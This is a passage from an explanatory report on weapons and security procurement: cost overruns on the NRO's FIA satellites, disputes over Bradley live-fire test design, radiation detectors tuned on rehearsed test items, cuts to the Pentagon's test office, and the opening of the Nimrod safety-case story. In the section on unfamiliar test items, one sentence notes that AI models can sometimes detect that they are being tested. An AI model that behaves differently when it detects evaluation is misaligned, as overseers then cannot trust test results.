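| NPOESS (weather), 2003 | $7.2 billion | $8.8 billion | $11.4 billion, for four satellites instead of six |
| AEHF (communications), 2004 | $6.0 billion | $8.7 billion | $6.1 billion |

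The independent estimates for the first two programmes were closer than the programme offices' but still far too low. For the third, the programme office's estimate had barely changed by 2006, and the independent estimate looked too high. GAO concluded that the overruns happened mainly because the government kept starting programmes before it knew whether anyone could build what it wanted with the time and money available, rather than because of bad estimating. Under those conditions, even a rigorous estimate could be badly wrong.

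### How a low price became a larger programme

By its own account, the NRO had a realistic cost estimate when FIA began, and the estimate fitted under the spending cap that Congress had set. The NRO then negotiated a very low price with Boeing. Because budgets were shrinking and demand for intelligence was growing, officials used the difference to add work to the programme without adding money. They could have kept the difference in reserve in case Boeing's price proved too low.

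The programme started with a reserve of about $1 billion. The 2002 reviewers found that it had soon spent about $900 million of this on changes to its scope. One of them said that every major satellite programme then flying had needed a large reserve during development.

The claim that the first estimate was realistic is open to some doubt, because a Senate audit found that the NRO and Boeing had both "grossly underestimated" the cost. The two accounts can be partly reconciled if the estimate was reasonable for the original programme and officials never updated it as they added to the programme. The NRO later drew that lesson itself and said it should budget from the government's estimate instead of the negotiated price.

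### A fee that punished bad news

The contract's payment terms made the low price harder to correct. The NRO called the formula for Boeing's fee "tortuously complex", but almost all of the fee depended on how the final cost compared with the original bid.

As a hypothetical example of such a rule, suppose a firm bids $5 billion and can earn a $500 million fee, which shrinks steadily to zero as the overrun reaches 15%, or $750 million. Each extra dollar of cost then reduces the fee by about 67 cents, so an engineer who asks for $30 million of extra testing is asking the firm to give up $20 million of its fee. Once the overrun passes 15%, the fee is gone and the formula no longer provides any incentive.

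Both effects appeared on FIA. The NRO concluded that it had held Boeing to the original figure well after Boeing could no longer meet it. Boeing also held back its small reserve early on, although the risks were growing and spending it then might have exposed problems while there was time to try another design. By April 2002 the overrun had passed 15%. The reviewers noted that no award fee remained to encourage good performance or timely delivery, just when delivery had become the government's main concern.

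The NRO told the Senate that the contract terms also strongly discouraged contractors from discussing discrepancies, which kept them from raising problems early and delayed the government's response. In a renegotiation completed in 2003, the NRO reduced the weight given to cost and tied the fee mainly to delivery and to "mission assurance", the work of making sure that a satellite will function in orbit.

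### Total System Performance Responsibility

With enough engineers of its own, the government might have found the problems without waiting for Boeing to report them. But during the 1990s the Defense Department adopted a policy called Total System Performance Responsibility. It made the prime contractor responsible for the whole system's performance and gave it many of the technical decisions that government engineers had previously made or approved. Government staff moved from oversight to insight, as NASA's did in the programme that produced the Starliner spacecraft.

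The policy was part of a broader movement called acquisition reform, which favoured commercial parts and methods. There were reasonable arguments for it. Defence budgets had fallen after the Cold War, duplicate checking costs money, and officials expected a booming commercial satellite market to pay for part of the research. A firm that is responsible for the final result also seems, on paper, to have good reason to do the engineering well.

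GAO found that, in the programmes it studied, the government had wrongly assumed that contractors would keep enough systems engineers, who check that the parts of a system work together and meet the requirements. On the SBIRS High satellites, the contractor used far fewer than similar programmes had needed and dropped some verification work. Design flaws went unnoticed until components failed their tests. The government had also cut its own engineers, so it could no longer catch such problems. On two other programmes, its contracts did not entitle it to certain cost data.

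The NRO gave Boeing similar freedom. "We decided to let the rabbits mind the carrot patch," Munson said. One contract clause let Boeing propose changes that saved money without any cut in its price or fee. Boeing could approve a change itself if it did not affect documents the government controlled. The government could veto changes, and its boards approved the larger ones. In 2001 the boards approved changes to the satellites' orbit and weight that greatly reduced how much of a region the satellites could photograph. The NRO deleted the clause in June 2003.

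A House intelligence committee staff member called the approach a "big experiment", in which the government would reward the right things and the contractor would then make the right decisions. The NRO concluded that it had cut oversight too far. It wrote that Total System Performance Responsibility did not reduce the need for "a full and trained government program team".

### Who was left to check

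The NRO admitted that the first FIA team had relied on the contractor's resources. The team lacked the expertise to identify technical problems or recognise how much risk some of the new requirements added. The Senate audit found that expertise across the agency had declined considerably over 10 to 20 years. Dennis Fitzgerald, the NRO's deputy director, gave a milder view in a 2005 article for the Center for the Study of National Reconnaissance, the agency's research and history office. He wrote that new staff generally arrived with better skills than their predecessors but had less experience, and that one way to gain experience is to take risks the agency could no longer accept.

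The Defense Science Board's Young panel gave staffing figures for the Air Force's satellite-buying centre, which was separate from the NRO but drew on the same kinds of people. The centre had 1,428 authorised posts for engineering and management officers in 1992 and 856 by 2003. The number of colonels and lieutenant colonels had dropped by 62%, while posts for lieutenants had risen from 76 to 315. Programme managers stayed about two years on average, far less than it takes to develop a satellite. The panel concluded that without significant improvements the government's staff could not manage even the programmes already under way.

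American agencies can also get expertise from federally funded research and development centres. These are private, usually non-profit organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements and do not compete to build the systems they assess. The Aerospace Corporation is one such centre, working on military space. These centres can pay engineers more flexibly than a government department and keep them on one subject for decades. The NRO wrote that a programme manager who lacks the centres' help proceeds "at our own peril", but it also reported a severe shortage of their staff across military and intelligence space work. In 2005, six years after signing the FIA contract, the NRO moved more of the centres' staff to the programme.

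These specialists are few, and the same people reappear. The Aerospace Corporation's president and one of its senior vice presidents, Wanda Austin, sat on the Young panel, which recommended making full use of centres like Aerospace. Austin also led the panel that examined FIA's cost estimates in 2004. Their advice may well have been right, but a government short of expertise has trouble finding reviewers who know the subject and have no stake in the answer.

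### How the problems came out

In May 2002 Boeing was still sending the government reassuring progress reports. By then a review panel had found the project far behind schedule and likely to cost $2 billion to $3 billion more than its $5 billion budget, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Physics Today's *Death of a spy satellite program* (2007). A House committee staff member complained to the NRO's reviewers that the government and the contractor had consistently told Congress that the programme was on track, and that it now appeared to be years late and billions of dollars over budget.

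Secrecy made checking harder. Inspectors general investigating in the summer of 2002 found that programme officials had often briefed Congress and other overseers at too low a level of classification to discuss the most sensitive parts of the design. The officials also kept no record of whether they had discussed those parts. The contract did not clearly document some major design changes.

Boeing's manager, Nowinski, had spent 28 years at the CIA and become one of the government's leading experts on spy satellites. He disputed that the firm had concealed its difficulties. "Look, we did report problems," he told the New York Times, but "it was certainly in my best interests to be very optimistic" (quoted in McCune, 2007, *Spectacular Failure*). A progress report can list every known fault and still mislead if it assumes that the engineers will fix each one quickly.

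The NRO's findings on the fee support Nowinski's account of the incentives. The Defense Science Board's panel found that on some space programmes, government officials as well as contractors' staff had recognised problems but not reported them to senior people, because they believed those people had told them not to or did not want to know.

The panel judged that FIA, as it stood in late 2002, was "not executable", but thought that more money and a new schedule could save it. In November 2003, after renegotiating the contract, the NRO told congressional staff that the technical design was solid and the budget covered all anticipated needs, but warned that the schedule was very demanding and the optical payload difficult. Its own staff were now looking closely at Boeing's factories, and their concerns had led Boeing to suspend production of batteries and power electronics. Faults at a chip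 supplier had already halted deliveries of a key type of processor.

In spring 2005 Fitzgerald, by then acting director, wrote to the House intelligence committee that Boeing had failed to control its subcontractors, who were doing more than half the work. Boeing's performance score for the previous six months would have been zero, and Fitzgerald put the firm on a watch list that barred it from new NRO contracts without special approval. In the same letter, he still asked Congress not to cancel FIA, because no alternative could be ready before the existing satellites wore out.

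The letter also announced that Lockheed Martin would help check that FIA's satellites would work in orbit. Hardly anyone else knew how to do this, but Lockheed Martin was also the rival with the most to gain if Boeing failed. A few months later the government cancelled the optical satellites and gave Lockheed Martin a contract for another satellite of the older design. Nothing in the NRO's papers suggests that the check was unfair. A Boeing spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2005) that the firm was disappointed, understood the issues and had acted aggressively on them.

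Boeing kept the radar satellites, and four were in orbit by 2016. The NRO praised its work on them, according to the Lexington Institute's *NRO Lauds Boeing Performance On Radar Spysat*. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the NRO had hired an incompetent firm. Arms Control Wonk's *FIA Autopsy* (2007) mainly blames requirements that were unrealistic for the money, technology and expertise available. That explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the low bid does. But a stronger government staff would have had a better chance of noticing that the requirements were unrealistic before signing the contract.

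### What the failure cost

Published figures for FIA range from $4 billion to $18 billion, mainly because they measure different things. SpaceWar, following the New York Times, put the loss at "at least $4 billion". The larger figures are forecasts of what the programme would have cost if it had continued, which was at least $15 billion according to Aviation Week and as much as $18 billion according to McCune. A news summary, *Boeing spysat program behind schedule, over budget* (2003), also gives a figure of $4 billion, but for money the Defense Department had taken from other programmes to cover FIA's overruns.

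The contract's original value is uncertain too, because it was secret. Analysts guessed $4.5 billion at the time of the award, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Team Wins Satellite Contract*. Later accounts give $5 billion or $6 billion.

According to the NRO's papers, its development budget for Boeing's satellites in November 2003 was $10.3 billion, including about $8.5 billion for the years up to September 2005. This budget also covered the radar satellites. A loss of $4 billion or somewhat more on the optical satellites is therefore plausible, but the government could not have lost $15 billion or $18 billion on them by the time it cancelled them.

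### The NRO's reforms

The NRO now requires a team from outside each programme to assess it before approval. The criteria include the number and experience of the government staff, the contract's incentives and the planned tests. Further reviews follow at later stages or when warning signs appear. The cost group began working with technical specialists on its major estimates. The 2004 panel later found that the technical evaluators in the 1999 contest had not properly told the cost evaluators about the risks. The cost group also stopped accepting promised savings from "commercial practices" without detailed evidence.

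The cost group also changed the figure it recommends for budgets from the median cost to the average, which is higher because satellite costs can rise much further above expectations than they can fall below them. The Defense Science Board's panel was more cautious still and wanted budgets with an 80% chance of being enough. In its illustration, a programme that needs $5 billion to meet that standard would get $3.75 billion if the government budgeted for an even chance, and $2.5 billion if it used a competitive bid as the budget.

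The agency wrote these descriptions of its reforms while FIA was still in trouble. They show that it understood the criticisms, but they do not show that later programmes went better.

### From cost claims to safety claims

FIA failed on cost and performance, and nobody's life depended on the satellites passing a safety review. But an underpriced contract can also make a system less safe. The Young panel described a programme manager constrained by fixed requirements, a fixed budget, a fixed schedule and a launch rocket that limits size and weight. When a problem arises and none of these can change, the manager has to accept a higher risk of failure, for example by skipping tests and leaving out spare parts. Each decision looks tolerable, but together they can make failure likely. The panel thought FIA was in this position in late 2002, with a test programme so weak that it endangered the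 mission.

The NRO confirmed part of this. FIA's developers had often skipped tests of individual parts and relied on later tests of the assembled system, which saved money but made faults in new technology hard to find and isolate. A joint task force of the NRO and the Air Force looked beyond FIA and found a strong link between reduced testing in the 1990s and a rise in faults in orbit. For a crewed or armed system, the same cuts in testing would remove much of the evidence behind a safety case.

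The winner's curse can also apply to safety estimates. A buyer who asks several firms to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and chooses the firm with the lowest estimate, will tend to pick the one that has most underestimated the danger. Fee terms can do similar harm if a firm loses money by reporting a hazard, just as Boeing lost money by admitting an overrun.

But safety claims are harder to correct than cost claims. Although few government staff were checking, it became clear within three years that Boeing's price was too low, because bills arrived and deadlines passed. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster on each use will usually give no such warning. The NRO's cost group could also compare its forecasts with what past programmes had cost, which is how it knew that its error was 15%. There are seldom enough rare accidents to check estimates of their probability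 in the same way.

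## The Bradley fighting vehicle and port radiation detectors: who designs and runs the test

A buyer can sometimes stage a rare accident instead of waiting for one. An army, for example, can load a new vehicle for battle and fire a missile at it. But someone has to choose the missile, the load and the point of aim, and those choices can largely determine the result. In two American disputes, over the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle in the 1980s and over radiation detectors for ports in 2007, the organisation that ran the test also wanted to buy the product.

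### Firing at a loaded vehicle

The Bradley is a tracked, armoured vehicle with a gun turret. It carries soldiers into battle and fights alongside tanks. The infantry version, the M2, carries nine soldiers, and the cavalry version, the M3, carries five. The Army planned to buy nearly 7,000 Bradleys.

In the 25 years before 1984, the United States hardly ever tested complete armoured vehicles by firing real weapons at them. A Canadian research establishment ran the last full series of trials in 1959, and analysts based computer models on the results, according to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987). In 1984 the Defense Department started Joint Live Fire, a programme to fire Soviet weapons at American equipment and American weapons at Soviet equipment.

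A live-fire target can be "full-up", with fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid on board, or inert, with none of these or with harmless substitutes. A full-up target can show whether the vehicle will burn or explode, but a single shot may destroy it. An inert target survives more shots, and testers can trace the damage more easily. In an early test, three shots at an old hulk loaded with fuel and ammunition each caused an explosion or an uncontrolled fire. The testers also fired at an American tank with water in its fuel tanks and dummy ammunition. They learned a lot about damage behind the armour, but could not tell whether the tank would have burned. GAO thought the two targets were too different for a fair comparison of the methods.

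Live-fire tests measure vulnerability, the probability that a hit destroys the target. The chance of losing a vehicle in battle also depends on how likely the enemy is to attack it and hit it. In an example from GAO, the enemy has a 40% chance of attacking, an attack has a 70% chance of scoring a hit, and a hit has a 50% chance of destroying the vehicle. Multiplied together, these give a 14% chance of losing it. Better tactics could halve that figure without any change to the armour, which was part of the Army's case for the Bradley.

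### What Burton and the Army disagreed about

Air Force Colonel James Burton managed the programme for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which supervises the Army, Navy and Air Force. He wanted to find out what would kill or injure a crew and how to change vehicles so that fewer died. Testers at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory mainly wanted data to check their computer models. Burton and the Army's vice chief of staff, General Maxwell Thurman, testified about the Bradley at a House hearing in January 1986, according to a reposted account, *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023).

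Their different aims led to different tests. Burton rejected an Army plan for testing another vehicle partly because it used inert targets, and asked for most of the shots to be fired at fully loaded vehicles. After he left the programme, a revised plan went back to mostly inert targets. In the Bradley's first test series, in 1985, the Army fired ten shots at fully loaded vehicles but aimed all ten to miss the ammunition.

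The Army aimed its ten shots to avoid the stored ammunition because its testers believed they already knew what such a hit would do, and they wanted to use their few shots on questions they could not answer. That is a sensible way to improve a computer model, but it misleads anyone who takes the ten results as a sample of what would happen in battle. If, hypothetically, one hit in five would reach the ammunition, ten randomly aimed shots would include at least one such hit about 89% of the time.

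The Army could have corrected for this by including expected losses from ammunition hits in its report. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the report gave no information on expected casualties or catastrophic losses, and that the test conditions made the Bradley look less vulnerable. The Army also tested only the M3, the version that carries fewer soldiers.

The official who monitored the same tests for the Defense Department gave a more worrying account, reporting that most anti-armour weapons had done considerable damage and that the stored ammunition would be a major danger to the crew. The official also warned about the halon gas in the fire extinguishers and the aluminium armour, which can produce a burning cloud of metal when a warhead pierces it. The official mainly measured casualties per shot, rather than damage to the vehicle.

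The two sides also argued about which weapons to use. Several were powerful enough to pierce any vehicle of the Bradley's type, and the Army said firing them at the Bradley alone would give observers a distorted impression. It therefore fired ten similar shots at a comparable foreign vehicle, whose name censors removed from GAO's report. The idea was reasonable, but the testers had to load the foreign vehicle with American ammunition, which generally contained more explosive than the vehicle's own. They acknowledged in their draft report that this could make the vehicle "respond more violently". The Army left that warning out of its report to Congress and cited the comparison as evidence that the Bradley was less vulnerable. Test officials said the substitution could have strongly affected only one of the ten shots.

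Burton's demands for realism were not always worth their cost. Many anti-tank weapons use a shaped charge, an explosive that shoots a fast jet of metal through armour. Burton wanted testers to fire these weapons from a distance, but fixing them to the vehicle and setting them off by remote control is cheaper and more precise. The Army later compared the two methods and found no consistent difference, although some of its comparisons used only three shots and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

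### Choosing where to aim

The Army began a second series of Bradley tests in 1986 but halted it in April because it could not agree with the Office of the Secretary of Defense on how to choose the shots. The Army wanted its test director to pick points inside an ellipse drawn over the middle of the vehicle. Gunners aim for the middle, and Army analysts said 68% of hits would fall inside the ellipse.

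Burton replied that the analysts had made a statistical mistake. If a gunner's errors follow a bell curve, 68% of shots land within one standard deviation of the centre horizontally, and 68% vertically, but only 39% land inside an ellipse that reaches one standard deviation in each direction. In combat records for the RPG-7, a common Soviet-designed grenade launcher, only 29% of hits fell inside the Army's ellipse.

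The Army's method would therefore have put too many shots in the middle of the vehicle. This mattered because of a separate controversy over moving the Bradley's less vulnerable parts towards its middle. A designer who knows where the shots will land can strengthen that area and do well in the test without making the vehicle much safer. GAO found no evidence that the Army meant to bias the sample, but judged that the method probably would have done so.

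Burton wanted to draw the shots at random from records of hits in past wars, which would stop anyone from choosing shots to get the result they wanted. The Army's testers objected that many random shots would be near-duplicates and would waste scarce vehicles. Combat records can also be misleading. During the Second World War, the US Eighth Air Force recorded where bullets and shell fragments had struck the B-17 bombers that returned. Parts with few recorded holes were often those where a hit had brought the aircraft down, so those hits were never recorded.

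Los Alamos National Laboratory, which reviewed the dispute, concluded that the two sides had different objectives and that both methods had strengths. The Board on Army Science and Technology, part of the National Research Council, then worked out a compromise that the Army adopted. Testers chose the direction and point of impact at random, dropped near-duplicates and kept only shots that would pass through the crew compartment. If a shot would clearly destroy the vehicle, they recorded a loss without firing. This met the Army's objection about waste while still counting hits on the ammunition. However, GAO pointed out that the tests could miss dangers to the crew that began outside the crew compartment.

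Even with random aiming, ten shots without a catastrophic loss could still occur if the true rate were about one in four, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the new plan included too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to give statistically significant results. The Army intended to fill the gaps with the computer models that the tests were supposed to check.

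### What changed on the Bradley

By December 1987 the test results had led the Army to decide to restow the ammunition inside the vehicle, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). The Army also planned to fit about 600 Bradleys with reactive armour, whose explosive blocks disrupt a shaped charge's jet, and eventually to modify 4,500. The changes would raise the vehicle's weight to 65,000 pounds.

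A later list, in GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990), includes extra armour against 30-millimetre shells, turret liners to protect the crew from flying debris, new fuel and ammunition storage, and changes to the fire extinguishers. The Army also fitted a 600-horsepower engine. Several of these changes address Burton's main concern, the dangers inside the vehicle after a weapon has pierced the armour.

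The live-fire tests came so late that the Army would have bought 5,000 of its 6,882 Bradleys by the time testing finished at the end of 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Each design change therefore meant either refitting vehicles already in service or leaving them as they were.

The Army's broader reply was that Bradleys do not fight alone, and that teams of Bradleys and modern tanks had shown their superiority over opposing forces. A critic answered in the Los Angeles Times' *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle* that this evidence came from training exercises, which the Army had not designed to measure the vehicles' performance. The Army was right that tactics can make up for thin armour, but it needed a separate test to show how far they did so for the Bradley, and GAO recommended one in November 1986.

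### The testing laws

Congress had already created a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to check how weapons perform in use. It did so in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5. Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, not to the Army, Navy or Air Force.

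*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the campaign group POGO, explains that operational testing checks whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specification. The distinction would have mattered for the British Chinooks, which met their contract but could not fly in cloud. The armed services still do much of the testing, while the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, oversees their work and reports its own view of the results.

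Live-fire testing at first came under a different part of the Pentagon, and no law required it until Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 1987. A new vehicle or aircraft covered by the law cannot go beyond its first small production batches until it has undergone realistic tests of how well it survives attack. Missiles and other munitions need similar tests of how well they destroy targets. The tests must come early enough for the maker to correct the design. The defence secretary can waive them by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the president can waive them in wartime.

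The act settled much of the argument about the Bradley in Burton's favour. It requires testers to use weapons the system is likely to meet in combat and to load the target with the flammable and explosive materials it would normally carry. They must put the main emphasis on possible casualties. The act also ordered the Army to test its improved Bradley against a special version designed to minimise casualties.

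The test office, DOT&E, now oversees live-fire as well as operational testing, and until recently it published annual reports. It reported, for example, that during a 2020 trial of a newer Bradley, the turret batteries in all six test vehicles overheated and released toxic fumes into the crew compartment. The programme manager, who was present, supported the recommendation to suspend the remaining manoeuvres, and the Army delayed its gunnery trial until it could fix the batteries.

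### The 2025 cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones, with no more than one senior executive. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons deliveries. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

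Sources differ on the office's size before the order. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 94 staff, while the letter from Warren's office cites 126 authorised civilian posts. The civilian posts in the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025. They fell to 30 in June and rose to 45 by January 2026, about half the May total.

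The number of weapons programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes came off the list because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, not because of staff cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. For about two months, they also lost access to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre like the Aerospace Corporation.

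GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed. A year is too short to expect much evidence of missed faults, especially since a smaller test office is less likely to document them.

In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth defended taking more risk in buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because soldiers can die when a weapon arrives late, as the shortage of Chinooks in Afghanistan showed. But testing is how a buyer learns whether a new weapon reduces the risk to the soldiers who use it. Congress had asked for a report on how the cuts affected testing, and by May 2026 the department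 had missed the deadline.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the Pentagon's test office "reckless and damaging". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross said in October 2025 that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Congress then passed a law requiring the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the office to carry out its legal duties. Warren and Norcross argued in August 2026 that the department was not complying.

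By then the office had also removed all its public annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from unclassified reports into a map of American weaknesses, according to Lebanon 24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft. Officials moved the reports to a secure network. The concern is plausible, but the law requires an unclassified version for Congress that can circulate without restrictions, and outsiders used the reports to check the services' claims about their weapons.

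The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. The Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Lebanon 24. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Radiation detectors that practised for the test

The Department of Homeland Security's dispute over its radiation detectors began with a weakness in its existing machines. Cargo entering the United States passes through radiation portal monitors. The older monitors detect radiation but cannot identify its source, so harmless ceramic tiles can set off the same alarm as highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons. After an alarm, customs officers usually send the cargo through a second monitor and check it with a handheld device that can identify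 materials.

The department's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office wanted new machines, called advanced spectroscopic portals, that would detect radiation and identify its source in one pass, reducing the number of second checks. GAO reported in 2006 that each new monitor cost about $377,000 or more. That July the department awarded contracts to three firms, Thermo, Raytheon and Canberra, as part of a plan to spend $1.2 billion over five years. Congress blocked full-scale purchases until the homeland security secretary certified that the machines would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness".

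The detection office compared the new machines with the old ones at the Nevada Test Site in February and March 2007. Aloise and Rhodes (2007), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the tests were biased. Before the formal tests, the office sent radioactive materials through the machines in "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals". The contractors recorded the readings and adjusted their software to recognise those materials. The office then used almost all the same materials, and most of the same combinations, in the formal tests.

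Aloise and Rhodes found two other problems. The first involved masking, in which a smuggler hides nuclear material among harmless goods that also give off radiation. Scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories had warned in November 2006 that the planned masking goods were too weak for a hard test. The detection office replied that it could not get stronger ones before the certification date, 26 June 2007. The office also tested the old system without its final check, in which customs officers must send the data from an unclear handheld reading to the agency's scientists.

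The office defended each decision. It said the rehearsals let staff practise collecting data and find errors before the results counted, and that contractors were on site to repair their machines and watch the data, as national laboratory staff were for the older monitors. It also said its masking goods matched the average radiation from cargo at a New York terminal and were not meant to show the limits of the new machines. But the office later wrote in a test document that the Nevada plan was meant to measure limitations as well as capabilities.

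The office also said it had run extra tests with 12 combinations of materials that neither its test staff nor the contractors knew in advance. It told GAO about these tests only in May 2007, after scoring the formal ones. The contractors used some of the nuclear materials every day to calibrate their machines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, had worked out how many runs the formal tests needed. The office did not consult it about the extra tests, so nobody could say how much statistical weight they carried.

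### What a rehearsed score means

A hypothetical example shows how much rehearsal can distort a comparison. Suppose a new detector correctly identifies 95% of the items its makers have practised on and 60% of new ones, while an older detector gets 75% right with or without rehearsal. If 80 items on a 100-item test were rehearsed, the new detector gets 76 of those and 12 of the other 20 right. It scores 88% and beats the older detector, even though it does worse on new items.

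| Share of test items rehearsed | New detector's score | Older detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% |
| Half | 77.5% | 75% |
| Four-fifths | 88% | 75% |
| All | 95% | 75% |

A buyer who sees only the 88% will choose the new detector, although it is worse for unfamiliar cargo. In this example, the ranking reverses once about 43% of the items are rehearsed. More runs with the same items make the 88% more precise but no closer to 60%.

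Reporting the two groups separately would expose the problem, but only roughly. With 20 unfamiliar items, the margin of error around the 60% is about 20 percentage points either way, so the buyer would need many more of them to be sure whether the older detector was better.

GAO did not publish separate scores of this kind for Nevada, so nobody can use the example to calculate how much the rehearsals inflated the real results. The rehearsals may have inflated the results less than the invented figures suggest if the software had learned general features of each material. The test could not show whether the software had learned those features or only the test items.

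### The later tests and the end of the programme

Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, announced an independent review in July 2007, and the department delayed certification. Outside experts agreed that computer simulations might help show how the machines would perform with goods that masked radiation more strongly. GAO thought simulations were a poor substitute for real materials. According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008), the report on a further phase of the Nevada tests did not fully disclose the limits of its results.

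The department ran more rigorous tests in 2008, and GAO accepted that the results were more credible. The new portals detected certain nuclear materials better than the old ones when the shielding was light, at about the level the government used to set its detection thresholds. With slightly more or less shielding, the difference was smaller. The department's standard for a "significant increase" required only a marginal improvement in detecting some of these materials, and the department had not finished tuning the older monitors to make them more sensitive. The detection office believed its tests were sufficient and planned to seek certification before completing the simulations.

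The department cancelled the programme in 2011 without starting full-scale production. The better tests had shown that the new portals had an advantage, but it was too narrow to settle whether they were worth their price. The rehearsed tests had made that question look much easier.

### Independence, realism and unfamiliar test items

A sound test needs an independent tester, realistic conditions and items the seller has not seen. A test can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

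Independence is of little use to testers if they cannot set the test conditions. Burton did not report to the Army, but he could not make it aim at the Bradley's ammunition. In the Nevada tests of the radiation detectors, the measurement laboratory decided how many runs were needed, but the office that wanted to buy the detectors chose what went through them. The Pentagon's test office has wider legal authority, but the 2025 order showed how much its capacity depends on the defence secretary, who is also responsible for the programmes it judges.

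Which test conditions count as realistic depends on what the buyer wants to know. Testing a radiation detector with average cargo is a good way to estimate how often it will delay trade, but a poor way to estimate whether it will catch a smuggler, who can look for the cargo that hides the material best. A gunner has less control over where a shot lands, so testing the Bradley against a random sample of past hits is better than using the worst possible hit every time. Evidence from real use, such as the soldiers' reports that became important in the Ajax case, avoids some of these problems but comes after people have faced the danger.

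Keeping test items from the seller matters most when the product is easy to adjust. A contractor can retune a detector's software overnight, while moving a vehicle's armour takes months. Secrecy alone may not be enough for AI models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A contractor also cannot fix what went wrong if it never sees it, so buyers usually let the contractor practise on one set of items and keep another for the formal test. The buyer then has to replace any held-back items whose results it reveals, since the contractor can use them to prepare for the next test.

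## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that the buyer did not check

A buyer depends on written analysis of the design for conditions that nobody has tested. The UK Ministry of Defence had a lot of this analysis for the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, did most of the work on a safety case for the fleet, and the ministry approved it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but nobody had assessed that hazard properly.

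The ministry let the Nimrod keep flying based on a safety case that its own team had not read carefully, although it kept the Chinook Mk3 on the ground for lack of a safety case it could rely on.

In December 2007 the defence secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why. He published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. Haddon-Cave had no legal power to compel evidence, worked in ministry premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, a comment for the London Review of Books, Pennington nevertheless wrote that the findings left no doubt about the review's independence, since it named the people it blamed.

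### How fuel reached a hot pipe

The Nimrod had a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. The duct ran along the bottom of a dry bay, a compartment not meant to contain loose fuel, next to the No. 7 fuel tank. But fuel pipes with many couplings that could leak also ran through the bay, and SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, notes that leaked fuel could pool where the duct was. Parts of the hot-air system reached about 400°C.

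The danger built up over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra cooling system to it in about 1979, which put more hot pipe in the bay. In about 1989, British Aerospace also added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. Both firms' aircraft businesses later became part of BAE Systems.

XV230 caught fire minutes after refuelling in flight. According to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and the next most likely source was a leaking coupling. The fuel probably soaked into a gap in the insulation around the hot pipe and ignited there. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out.

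Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF board of inquiry spent seven months working from photographs and recovered recordings, and British and American accident investigators confirmed its main conclusions. BAE first responded to the review by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair about the source of the fuel, but every source that Haddon-Cave thought possible involved fuel escaping close to the same hot duct. A safety case should have dealt with that danger however the fuel got there.

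### Hazard H73

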